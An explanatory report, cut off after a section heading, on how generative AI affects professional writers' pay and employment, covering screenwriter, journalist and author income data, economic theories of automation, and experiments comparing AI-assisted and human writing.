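# Generative AI and the livelihoods of professional writers

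## How professional writers earn money and what replacement would mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The kind that matters most to writers is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on a great deal of text and writes new text in response to instructions. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and its internal settings are adjusted to reduce its errors. It then writes by predicting one fragment at a time. LLMs reached the general public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could ask for a press release, a news summary, a film outline or a chapter of a novel. People earn a living by writing all of these, and writers, employers and economists have since argued over how much of that income writers have lost, or will lose, to the software.

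Screenwriters, newspaper reporters, copywriters and novelists may write similar amounts in a year, but they are paid on very different terms. Those terms determine where any losses from AI would show up and how quickly.

### How the money reaches writers

American screenwriters have the most elaborate pay arrangements. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), negotiates a contract with the Hollywood studios, the Minimum Basic Agreement, which sets the minimum studios may pay. Studios pay film writers in instalments. Under the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), an original screenplay for a film costing $5 million or more earns at least $173,215: $69,228 on delivery of a treatment (a prose outline of the story), $69,228 for the first draft and $34,759 for the second. Writers with a track record negotiate more, and an agent generally takes 10%.

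Television writers mostly work in a "writers' room" for weekly pay, which is good but lasts only as long as the room is open. A staff writer, the most junior grade, gets at least $6,024 a week when hired week to week. With a guarantee of 20 weeks' work out of 26, the minimum drops to $5,164 a week, or about $103,000 for the 20 weeks. Writer-producers, the senior writers who also help make the show, get a minimum of $9,223 to $12,304 a week, depending on the length of the guarantee.

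Screenwriters also receive residuals, which are payments made when a film or episode is shown or sold again. In an example from the WGA's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025), a studio licenses a film to Netflix for $2.5 million and the writers receive 1.2%, or $30,000. A half-hour network comedy that reruns in prime time earns its writer $13,781 for each rerun. Only credited writers receive residuals, so someone who rewrote half the script but lost the credit gets none. If one writer has the story credit on a film and another has the screenplay credit, the first gets 25% of revenue-based residuals and the second gets 75%. A credit is therefore worth money for years, which is one reason screenwriters care so much about who counts as the author of a first draft and whether an AI system can.

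Staff journalists earn a salary. In May 2023, reporters at American newspaper publishers averaged $53,700 a year and editors $71,400, against $65,470 for all American employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special edition of BLS data for Newspaper Week* (2024). The salary pays for their time, so software that halves the hours a story takes does not by itself lower a reporter's pay. Reporters lose income if the publisher then decides it needs fewer of them.

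Freelance and commercial writers (copywriters, writers of product pages and company newsletters, many magazine journalists) charge a fee per piece. The customer usually pays only once, however long the text stays in use. The equivalent for book authors is a "buy-out", a lump sum in exchange for the whole copyright. Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer (2022), in *UK Authors’ Earnings and Contracts 2022*, found that 32% of the British authors they surveyed had signed at least one, up from 25% in the 2018 survey. Freelancers paid this way have very little protection, because a client can stop ordering without giving notice or a reason. Their lost work also doesn't appear in redundancy statistics.

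Novelists with a publisher receive an advance before sales begin, and are then paid royalties, a share of sales, once these exceed the advance. If the advance is £5,000 and the royalty is £1 a copy, the author earns nothing further from the first 5,000 copies. In the British survey, royalty rates averaged about 11% for hardbacks, 15% for paperbacks and 24% for e-books, with some calculated on the book's price and others on the publisher's receipts. Among authors who spend at least half their working time writing, 40% had never received an advance.

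Self-publishers sell their books directly, mostly through Amazon's Kindle store, so they keep the publisher's share of revenue but also take on its costs. Thomas and colleagues found that nearly half of the authors who had self-published in the past year had put in their own money, and that self-publishers spent about £1,575 on average. Income varies widely by genre for self-publishers, as it does for novelists generally. The Authors Guild (2023), the main American association of book authors, reported that full-time romance writers had a median book income of $31,725 in 2022, compared with $5,000 for full-time literary novelists.

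Many professional writers do more than one kind of work. The Authors Guild found that the median full-time American author earned $10,000 from books in 2022, and $20,000 including income from editing, teaching, speaking, copywriting and journalism. Many novelists therefore rely on the kind of work that a business might now give to a chatbot. A slump in commercial copywriting would reduce their income even if their readers kept buying their books.

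### Four meanings of "replacement"

People use "replacement" for at least four different events, and much of the disagreement about AI and writers comes from treating them as the same.

Software can do one task within a writer's job. A reporter who used to spend two hours typing up an interview now has the recording transcribed in a minute, starts on the story, and keeps the job and the salary. If the reporter uses the saved time to do better reporting, the reporter becomes worth more to the newspaper, which economists call complementarity. They call it substitution when software does work that a writer would otherwise have been paid to do.

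An employer can hire fewer writers or pay them less. Suppose a studio has an LLM draft a screenplay and then hires a writer only to redo it. The WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* lists a minimum of $57,500 for a "page one" rewrite for a high-budget film, in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. That is less than half the $126,899 minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment, which covers two drafts. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from cutting their pay this way.

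A buyer can produce the text without hiring a writer. For example, a small hotel's owner who used to pay a freelancer a few hundred dollars to describe the rooms for its website might ask ChatGPT to do it instead.

Readers can also turn to chatbots instead of publications. Someone who wants to know whether a landlord may keep a deposit asks a chatbot and never opens the newspaper's advice page, so the newspaper loses the visit and the advertising money that came with it. This reduces the income that pays for the writing, even though nobody has dismissed a writer or cancelled an order. Any later cuts would be attributed to falling revenue.

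Different records cover different events. Payroll data would show a studio or newspaper hiring fewer people, but not the hotel owner. Freelance marketplace records might include the hotel owner, but they contain nothing about the tenant with the deposit. Tasks can change a great deal without a single job disappearing. These changes can also gradually lead to job losses. For example, if software saves ten employees a few hours a week each, an editor may decide not to replace an eleventh who retires.

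### Pay and employment before ChatGPT

Each of these losses can have causes other than AI. Several writing trades were already in trouble in 2022, so a fall since then proves little about AI's effect until it is compared with the earlier trend.

Hollywood is unusual because pay was falling while work was plentiful. The WGA's *Writers Are Not Keeping Up* (March 2023) reported that median weekly pay for writer-producers had dropped 4% over a decade, or 23% after inflation. The share of television writers working at the contract minimum rose from 33% in the 2013–14 season to 49% in 2021–22. Among co-producers, a middling rank, the share rose from 10% to 59%. Film writers' median pay fell 14% after inflation in five years.

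The guild blamed streaming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade*, broadcast networks traditionally ordered seasons of around 20 episodes and employed writers for ten months, whereas streaming services favoured seasons of eight to ten episodes. A story editor, one step or so above staff writer, typically worked 20 weeks on a streaming series and 35 on a network one. So many of these writers lost more over a year than the fall in weekly pay suggests.

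The guild had a stake in these figures, which it published six days before opening contract talks in which it sought higher pay. The AMPTP, the alliance of producers that bargains for the studios, answered in May that the 2020 contract had already raised streaming residuals by 46% starting in 2022, and that many writers had only just begun to receive the money. That is a fair point about residuals, but it doesn't change the weekly pay figures. The pay data end with the 2021–22 season, before ChatGPT was released.

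Hollywood writing employment was at the top of a boom in 2022, so comparisons that start in that year start from a high point. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) counted 3,011 television writing jobs in the 2018–19 season, 2,722 in 2019–20 and 3,138 in 2022–23, when 362 series under its contract aired. The number of writers working in film and television also rose. According to WGA West, the guild's larger branch, more than 5,900 reported employment in 2021, a year still disrupted by the pandemic. The 2022 total was around 6,800, calculated from the drop that TheWrap (2024) reported for the strike year that followed. The guild describes the period as a massive run-up in streaming series, followed by a pullback once Wall Street wanted profits sooner.

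Book authors' incomes had been falling for longer, at least in Britain. Among authors who spend at least half their working time writing, median income from self-employed writing fell from £17,608 in 2006 to £12,455 in 2014, £11,329 in 2018 and £7,000 in 2022, all in 2021 pounds. The share who lived on writing alone fell from 40% to 19%. The 2022 result needs some care because Thomas and colleagues received 2,759 replies from about 60,000 writers, each survey reached different people, and the £7,000 refers to the 2020–21 tax year, when Covid had closed bookshops, theatres and film sets. In their data, total personal income, from writing and everything else, was about 10% below its 2016–17 level in real terms by 2019–20 and 20% below it by 2020–21, so roughly half of the drop came before the lockdowns had much effect.

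The American record is more mixed. Full-time authors' median income from all their writing-related work fell from $25,000 in 2009 to $20,300 in 2017, according to Publishers Weekly's *Breaking Down Financial Woes for Writers* (2019), and the Authors Guild's figure for 2022 was similar, at $20,000. But median income from books alone rose 9% after inflation between 2018 and 2022, according to Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023), with full-time authors accounting for all of the increase. Full-time self-publishers with at least four years' experience did best, with their median rising from $13,700 to $24,000.

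These medians can fall because more beginners have joined, even if no established writer earns less. Mary Rasenberger, the Authors Guild's executive director, pointed out that authors who had been publishing since 2013 saw their writing income rise from $6,250 to $8,170 by 2017. Including newcomers lowered the overall median to $6,080. If LLMs make it easier to produce a book, they could bring in many more beginners, which would make later surveys harder to interpret.

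Newspapers had the longest and steepest decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* series counts 490,600 jobs at American newspaper publishers in 1990, 395,600 in 2005, 201,100 in 2015 and 106,000 in 2022, a loss of 78% before chatbots could have played any part. The usual explanation, given in The Hill's *New data shows newspaper revenues down sharply*, is that readers moved to the internet, revenue fell, and publishers responded by cutting jobs and merging.

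Newspaper jobs fell by about 8% a year between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, about 83,000 would have been left in 2025, close to the bureau's figure of 82,200. The total alone therefore gives no sign of an effect from AI, though AI could still have had one if the decline would otherwise have slowed.

That total also includes printers, drivers and advertising staff. The number of newspaper newsroom employees, the people who produce the news, fell 57%, from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. Over the same years, newsroom jobs at outlets that started online grew from 7,400 to about 18,000. Counting radio and television as well, newsroom employment fell 26%, nearly all of it before 2014. Newspaper employment has become a poor proxy for employment in journalism as a whole. Fortune (2025), citing researchers at Northwestern University, reported that newspapers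 employed 71% of American journalists two decades ago and 29% now.

Freelance commercial writers are the least documented group. The wage survey behind the salary and newsroom figures excludes the self-employed, and the author surveys reach copywriters only if they also publish under their own names. A copywriter who lost half her clients in 2023 would appear in almost none of this data. The best evidence on these writers comes from online freelance marketplaces, which record each job when a client posts it.

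## What economic theory predicts when text becomes cheap

Economic models of labour-saving machines give no single answer for writers. The same software could increase demand for one kind of writing and ruin the market for another. For commercial work, a lot depends on how much more text clients buy when the price drops, and on whether they still need a writer to produce it. Books and films are more complicated because a few titles earn most of the money and nobody can reliably pick them in advance.

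### Displacement and productivity

Much of the later work on AI and jobs starts from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which divides production into tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can perform. Automation moves some tasks from people to capital. This displacement effect reduces workers' share of the value produced. In the opposing productivity effect, cheaper production increases output, so firms need more of the tasks that people still do.

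Total pay equals the value produced multiplied by the workers' share of it. Suppose a marketing agency produces $1 million of value a year and its writers receive 60%, or $600,000. If software takes over the first drafts and the writers' share drops to 45%, their total pay falls to $450,000. The agency would have to produce a third more value, $1.33 million, for them to earn $600,000 again, and that growth isn't guaranteed.

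The productivity effect depends on how much money the automation saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo are most worried about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little. Their example is automated customer service. An LLM costs almost nothing per article, so the saving is large if the text is fit to publish. But if an LLM replaces a freelancer who would have charged $40 for an article, and an editor has to spend an hour repairing the LLM's version, the freelancer still loses the job and most of the saving disappears.

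The benefits can also go to workers in other occupations, so a technology can help workers in general while harming writers. A hotel owner who saves a few hundred dollars on room descriptions might spend it on repainting the rooms, which helps painters. When American farms mechanised, workers' share of the value of farm output fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, yet demand for labour rose across the economy because industry was expanding.

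New tasks for people can offset the work lost to automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They estimate that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%, so new tasks don't always make up for displacement. For writers, the new tasks might include correcting machine drafts, if clients pay properly for it.

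The effect on writers also depends on which tasks the software takes over. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Gans, draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson to explain why pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If software transcribes a reporter's interviews, the remaining work is mostly finding and judging stories. Fewer people can do that, so pay may rise even if there are fewer jobs. If software writes the story and leaves someone to check the names and dates, more people can do the job, so pay may fall.

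*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) offers a more hopeful version of this argument. One bad part can spoil a whole product, as a false accusation can spoil an otherwise excellent investigation, so the hours a reporter saves on routine tasks can raise the value of the remaining work. Measures of "exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, would then overstate the number of jobs at risk.

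Spending records could provide evidence against either prediction. If publishers and agencies that use LLMs heavily kept paying writers the same share of their revenue, the case for displacement would look weak. The more hopeful prediction would be in doubt if writers used the time they saved to produce more pieces for lower fees, with no improvement in quality.

### How much more text would clients buy?

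*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses a model to explain the history of manufacturing employment. In the model, competition keeps the price of a product equal to the hourly wage divided by the output per hour, so a labour-saving technology lowers the price. The industry that adopts the technology gains jobs if the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent, is above 1, and loses jobs if it is below 1.

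Suppose a group of copywriters sells 100 product pages a month. Each page takes ten hours at $50 an hour, so a page costs $500 and the group is paid for 1,000 hours. An LLM then cuts the time per page by 40%, the saving Noy and Zhang measured in a 2023 experiment with professionals. A page now takes six hours, and competition lowers its price to $300. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, clients order 0.6^(−*e*) times as many pages. Each page takes 0.6 times as long, so paid hours are multiplied by 0.6^(−*e*) × 0.6, or 0.6^(1−*e*).

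| Elasticity (*e*) | Pages clients want | Paid hours if writers produce them all | Paid hours if clients produce 30% themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 775 | 542 |
| 1 | 167 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 1.5 | 215 | 1,291 | 904 |

Paid hours fall by about 23% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stay the same if it is 1 and rise by about 29% if it is 1.5. Hourly pay is still $50, so the copywriters' total income changes by the same percentages. But if clients use the LLM to produce 30% of the pages themselves, the 29% rise becomes a fall of about 10%. At an elasticity of 1.5, the copywriters earn less than before if clients produce more than about 23% of the pages.

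Optimists often mention the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this carries over to jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and technology cannot easily take over the work. In the bottom row of the table, demand does respond strongly, but a moderate amount of do-it-yourself writing still wipes out the gain.

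### Where the example could go wrong

The example assumes that competition forces writers to pass the whole saving on to clients. Union minimums can prevent this. A screenwriter on a fixed fee who finishes a draft in 40% less time earns the same fee, which is about two-thirds more per hour. Television writers on weekly pay have less protection, because a writers' room that works faster can close sooner.

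Prices can also fall by a larger percentage than working time. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, and one described clients who offered less because, they said, AI could do the work too. If the $500 page fell to $200 but still took six hours, the copywriter's pay would drop from $50 to $33 an hour. Hasan calls the wider problem the "adoption bind", in which freelancers adopt AI to keep up while competitors and clients with the same tools push prices down.

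Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen's rough estimates for cotton cloth fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and those for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. At first, lower prices let many more people afford the product and made new uses for it practical. Later, most people had as much as they wanted. Writing markets probably vary in the same way. An online shop with 50,000 products and no descriptions might order a great many if they became cheap, whereas a hotel with twelve rooms needs twelve descriptions at any price. Bessen's estimates can't be used to work out the elasticity in either case.

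For copywriters, the most doubtful assumption in Bessen's model is that the product has no close substitute, or that the substitute's price stays fairly steady. Text straight from an LLM is a close substitute for a copywriter's text, and its price has fallen to almost nothing. Bessen also notes that demand for a product no longer helps workers once machines do the entire job. He considered this rare, since of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation. That history is reassuring about older machines, but it predates chatbots that can write a finished page. In *AI and Freelancers*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong call the stage at which further improvements in AI start to hurt an occupation its "inflection point".

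Finally, the table shows total hours for the whole group. If cheap drafting increases the number of copywriters by 30%, a 29% rise in total hours leaves each with about as much work as before.

Marketplace data can test much of this. After a 40% price cut, paid orders must grow by two-thirds to keep total hours constant. Growth well above that would count against the pessimists, provided that each order still took at least six hours. The optimistic case would fail if fees fell and paid orders did not grow.

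### Stars and surprise hits

Unlike product pages, novels and films don't compete mostly on price and adequacy, and a small number of them earn most of the income. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that small differences in talent can produce enormous differences in earnings. Two mediocre thrillers don't replace an excellent one for readers, and the author of the excellent one can serve a million readers with the same manuscript. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) disputes the link with talent, arguing that people want to read what others are reading, partly so that they can talk about it, and that an author can therefore become a star without being better than the rest.

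Both accounts suggest that cheap, competent text should harm the most successful authors least, because it can't easily replace an exceptional book and can't supply an established author's fame. Authors in the middle are more at risk because their readers might accept something similar instead.

Early evidence from self-published fiction is mixed. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 novels and other genre books sold on Amazon. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 10% of the top-selling 5%, which fits the superstar argument. They also made up 31% of new entrants to their genres' top 25 by the end of the period, up from almost none in early 2023, which fits it less well. However, the researchers ranked these books only against others in the sample,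 which contains very few from traditional publishers. A better test would be whether such books regularly push famous novelists off the national bestseller lists. If the stars' incomes fell faster than those of authors in the middle, that would count against both versions of the theory.

Another argument starts from how badly publishers and studios predict success. The screenwriter William Goldman said of the film business that "nobody knows anything". In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016) studied how this unpredictability matters when production becomes cheaper, using the example of recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008.

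In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, an investor releases a work if its expected revenue is higher than its cost. If investors could predict revenue perfectly, a lower cost would only add works that earn less than everything already on sale. Because investors predict badly, some of the works they used to reject turn out to be hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that tripling the number of releases benefited listeners nearly 20 times as much under realistic uncertainty as it would have under perfect prediction. The multiple depends on how much uncertainty they assume, and in the abstract of the version published in 2018 they wrote "substantially more" instead of giving a number.

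This applies to AI-written books only if the additional books have a reasonable chance of being good. Suppose one novel in ten succeeds. If 1,000 novels a year become 3,000 with the same odds, successes rise from 100 to 300. If only one in a hundred of the extra 2,000 succeeds, successes rise only to 120, and readers have to search through three times as many books to find them.

The first results are closer to the second case. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. The number of modestly used books rose, but AI books added only a little to the total benefit to readers. The hopeful view will be hard to defend if releases keep multiplying without a run of widely read books from authors who couldn't have finished one without AI, though such a run would be evidence for it.

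Even when the argument holds, readers gain first. A new hit may take its sales from other books, since people have only so much time to read. In a study of creative goods, Lam (2025) and a Stanford colleague found that generative AI crowded out work made without it, while the quality and variety of goods sold increased. Writers as a group gain only if readers spend more in total, and each writer gains only if that spending grows faster than the number of books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per selling book, over roughly the first three months on sale, was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. This suggests that spending in most genres is not keeping up with the number of books.

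### Would readers pay more for a human author?

Some writers hope people will pay more for human work, as they do for handmade furniture. This seems plausible for memoirs, where readers care that the events happened to the person describing them, and perhaps for literary fiction. It seems less likely for hotel descriptions, because a hotel owner has little reason to care who wrote them.

A premium also requires buyers to know what they are getting. None of the books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether they contained AI text. Suppose a reader would pay $6 for a human-written romance and $2 for a machine-written one, but can't tell them apart. If half the books are machine-written, a book of unknown origin is worth $4 to the reader on average. The human author loses a third of the price, and some human authors will stop writing at $4, which raises the share of machine-written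 books and lowers what the reader will pay even further. To protect their pay, workers may therefore need a reliable way to prove that a person made something. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) proposes this in its title.

Reliable labels would make the argument testable. If books with a trusted "human-written" label sold no more copies and at no higher price than similar books without one, human authorship would carry no meaningful premium. Purchases would be stronger evidence than the preferences people report in surveys.

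### Where experienced writers come from

Many writers learn by doing dull work for money. A junior reporter rewrites press releases, and a new copywriter writes the product pages that nobody else wants to write. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo treat such menial work as what juniors give in exchange for training. As Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026), the master trains the apprentice, who in return works for a while for less than the work is worth. If an LLM does the menial work, beginners have much less to offer in return for training.

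Employers could pay to train beginners, but a rival may then hire the people they trained. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* names this obstacle after the economist Gary Becker. Law firms get around it by billing clients for junior associates' work while the associates learn. A studio that pays a beginner to learn how to run a series has no guarantee that they will run their next series for the same studio.

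*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models the long-term consequences of automating entry-level work. Beginners learn practical skills by working alongside experts, and they have no savings to pay for training. Employers therefore automate more entry-level work than is good for society, since they save money immediately and the skills shortage falls on later generations. Ide estimates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower long-run annual growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35 points. These are rough illustrations that leave out any help AI gives to innovation.

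The danger varies by trade. According to the abstract of *Training in the Age of AI*, it depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above about 2.72, careers remain at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the whole career collapse. The ratio may be well above 2.72 for an experienced television showrunner, but it may not be for a writer of product pages, who has less to learn beyond what a capable novice already knows. Novelists mostly train themselves without pay, so they would be hurt mainly by losing the copywriting and journalism work that supports them while they learn.

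Ide also gives reasons why the damage might be smaller. Some junior tasks teach very little, so automating them doesn't reduce skill. AI assistants could make up for some missing experience, though they might also weaken the incentive to gain it. Employers may eventually create new junior jobs, but Ide calculates that even a 20-year gap leaves a permanent loss of know-how.

A fall in junior hiring is therefore only the first step in this argument, and it could have other causes. The argument predicts a shortage of people who can run a newsroom or a television series ten or twenty years later. Evidence against it could arrive sooner if people who started after 2022 reach mid-level jobs as quickly as earlier beginners did, and editors and producers are just as happy with their work. A shortage should also push up experienced writers' pay. If their pay stays flat while fewer juniors come through,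 either there is no shortage or employers need fewer experienced writers too.

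## Experiments on writers' output and readers' preferences

How much work writers lose to AI-generated text depends partly on how good the text is and how much a writer can still add to it. Researchers have tested both by giving an LLM to some people and not to others, or by showing readers two passages without telling them which one a person wrote. Most of these experiments, including some published in 2026, used models from 2023 and 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

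### Office writing with ChatGPT

The 40% time saving in the copywriting example comes from Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an online experiment from early 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, Noy and Zhang told a random half to sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and said they could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for a document editor instead. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for good work, and experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

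On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and those with it took 11 minutes less. Quality grades rose by 18%. People who had done badly on the first task gained the most. Their grades rose by one or two points on a seven-point scale and they finished sooner, while those who had done well kept their high grades and only saved time. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so being a good writer mattered much less once everyone had the same tool. If clients noticed this, good copywriters would find it harder to charge more than mediocre ones.

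The editing records are more worrying for writers than the time saved. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Those who edited spent about three minutes, mostly on superficial changes such as filling in a placeholder. Their final texts scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output, which Noy and Zhang also sent to the graders. An employer who saw those grades would have little reason to pay someone to relay ChatGPT's press release.

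The tasks suited ChatGPT, though, because they were short and generic, and nobody checked the facts. In the follow-up survey two weeks later, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. This is probably less of a problem now, since Noy and Zhang already noted that newer versions could look things up online.

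### Short stories with AI help

An experiment on fiction found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people, who were not chosen for their writing experience, to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, and the others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers could use AI.

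Writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided writers for novelty and 9.0% higher for "usefulness", which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Doshi and Hauser had tested everyone's creativity beforehand by asking for ten words as different from each other as possible. Among people who did badly on that test, access to five ideas raised ratings of how well written their stories were by up to 26.6%, which put them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

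The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea increased this similarity by about 11% of the range among unaided stories, and access to five increased it by about 9%. Each writer therefore did better by using the ideas, but readers overall got a narrower selection. This weakens the hope that a large increase in new books will bring many surprise hits, because that depends on the extra books being different from one another.

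Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested longer stories and varied how much control the writer had. They had 285 students each write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next, under one of three sets of rules. Some students could only approve or reject what ChatGPT produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Others supplied the idea and outline and left the drafting to ChatGPT. The rest worked with it at every stage.

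All three methods took about the same time. Relative to the students' unaided stories, the change in quality was 0.43 points worse on a seven-point scale when ChatGPT led than when the student and ChatGPT worked together throughout. The stories ChatGPT led were also less interesting than those the same students had written alone (4.72 against 4.96), and they were more alike. The stronger writers did worse when ChatGPT led than with either of the other methods.

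This suggests that a person's ideas and outline improve the result, which is some comfort to screenwriters who fear that studios will hire them only to tidy up a machine's draft. But the paper, which appeared in November 2026, used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old. The rules were also stricter than in most real jobs, since students in the ChatGPT-led group could not suggest anything.

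### Imitating famous authors

None of those writers was a professional novelist. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI with much stronger writers. They hired 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (an MFA is the usual postgraduate degree in creative writing), several of whom have since signed with major publishers. Each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors, from a list of 50 that included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each excerpt, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. They earned $75 an excerpt and had no deadline.

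In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of texts. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's passage. They left out the passages that the human writers were imitating, and checked that the results did not copy the books word for word.

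The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online from the United States and Britain. They compared the excerpts in pairs, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written excerpt or, with the author's original passage in front of them, the one closer to the author's style.

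| Judges | AI model | Chose the AI excerpt for quality | Chose the AI excerpt for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Instructions only | 27% | 29% |
| General readers | Instructions only | 57% | 51% |
| MFA writers | Fine-tuned | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 70% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the percentages derived from them in the first two rows. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If 80% of judges choose the AI excerpt, the odds are 4 for the AI and 0.25 for the human, so the ratio is 16. After fine-tuning, the ratio for the MFA writers' quality judgements was 1.87, which is equivalent to a real but modest 58% preference for the AI excerpts.

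Their companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that the experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time in the first round, and fine-tuned AI 62% of the time. The figures are probably higher because they count the majority verdict on each pair. The researchers also interviewed the MFA writers afterwards. Learning that they had preferred the AI caused what the researchers call an "identity crisis", in which the writers lost confidence in their taste and were no longer sure what good writing was.

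The general readers may matter more commercially, and they slightly preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning. But they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement about quality in the first round was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers. The 57% is therefore an average of very different tastes.

Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect as AI writing. Pangram, a detection program, flagged 97% of the AI excerpts in the first round but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and no human excerpts. In the first round, the MFA writers were less likely to choose the excerpts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, partly because these contained more clichés. After fine-tuning, this effect largely disappeared. This also affects Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues' Amazon figures, since detection software would probably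 have missed many books written by fine-tuned models, if there were any.

### The $81 novel

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate a saving of 99.7%. They acknowledge that the $81 buys only raw text. Someone still has to plan the book, choose among drafts, and make the chapters fit together. If an editor spent 200 hours on that at $50 an hour, the total would be about $10,000 and the saving would drop to 60%.

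The $25,000 figure is also an odd benchmark for novelists, most of whom don't work for a fee. A publisher that pays no advance can't save $25,000 by replacing the author, although it could keep the royalties. The comparison is much better suited to ghostwriters and others who sell a manuscript outright.

The experiment also put the human writers at a disadvantage. The MFA writers had to imitate someone else to order, which few novelists do for a living. They had 20 sample passages to study, plus whatever they had already read, while each fine-tuned model had trained on the author's complete works. The experiment included only 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models, one for each author, although the AI had a statistically clear lead in quality for 21 of the 30.

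Less formal tests suggest that the result doesn't depend on imitation. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted a quiz with eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers couldn't reliably identify the AI stories and preferred them. In a larger blind quiz that the New York Times ran in March 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report in a later version of their paper. Participants in both quizzes were self-selected, so they may not resemble book buyers in general, but 54% is close to the result for general readers before fine-tuning.

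### What happens when readers know

Publishers normally tell readers who wrote a book. Readers may enjoy a story less if they know a machine wrote it, and some human writers are relying on that.

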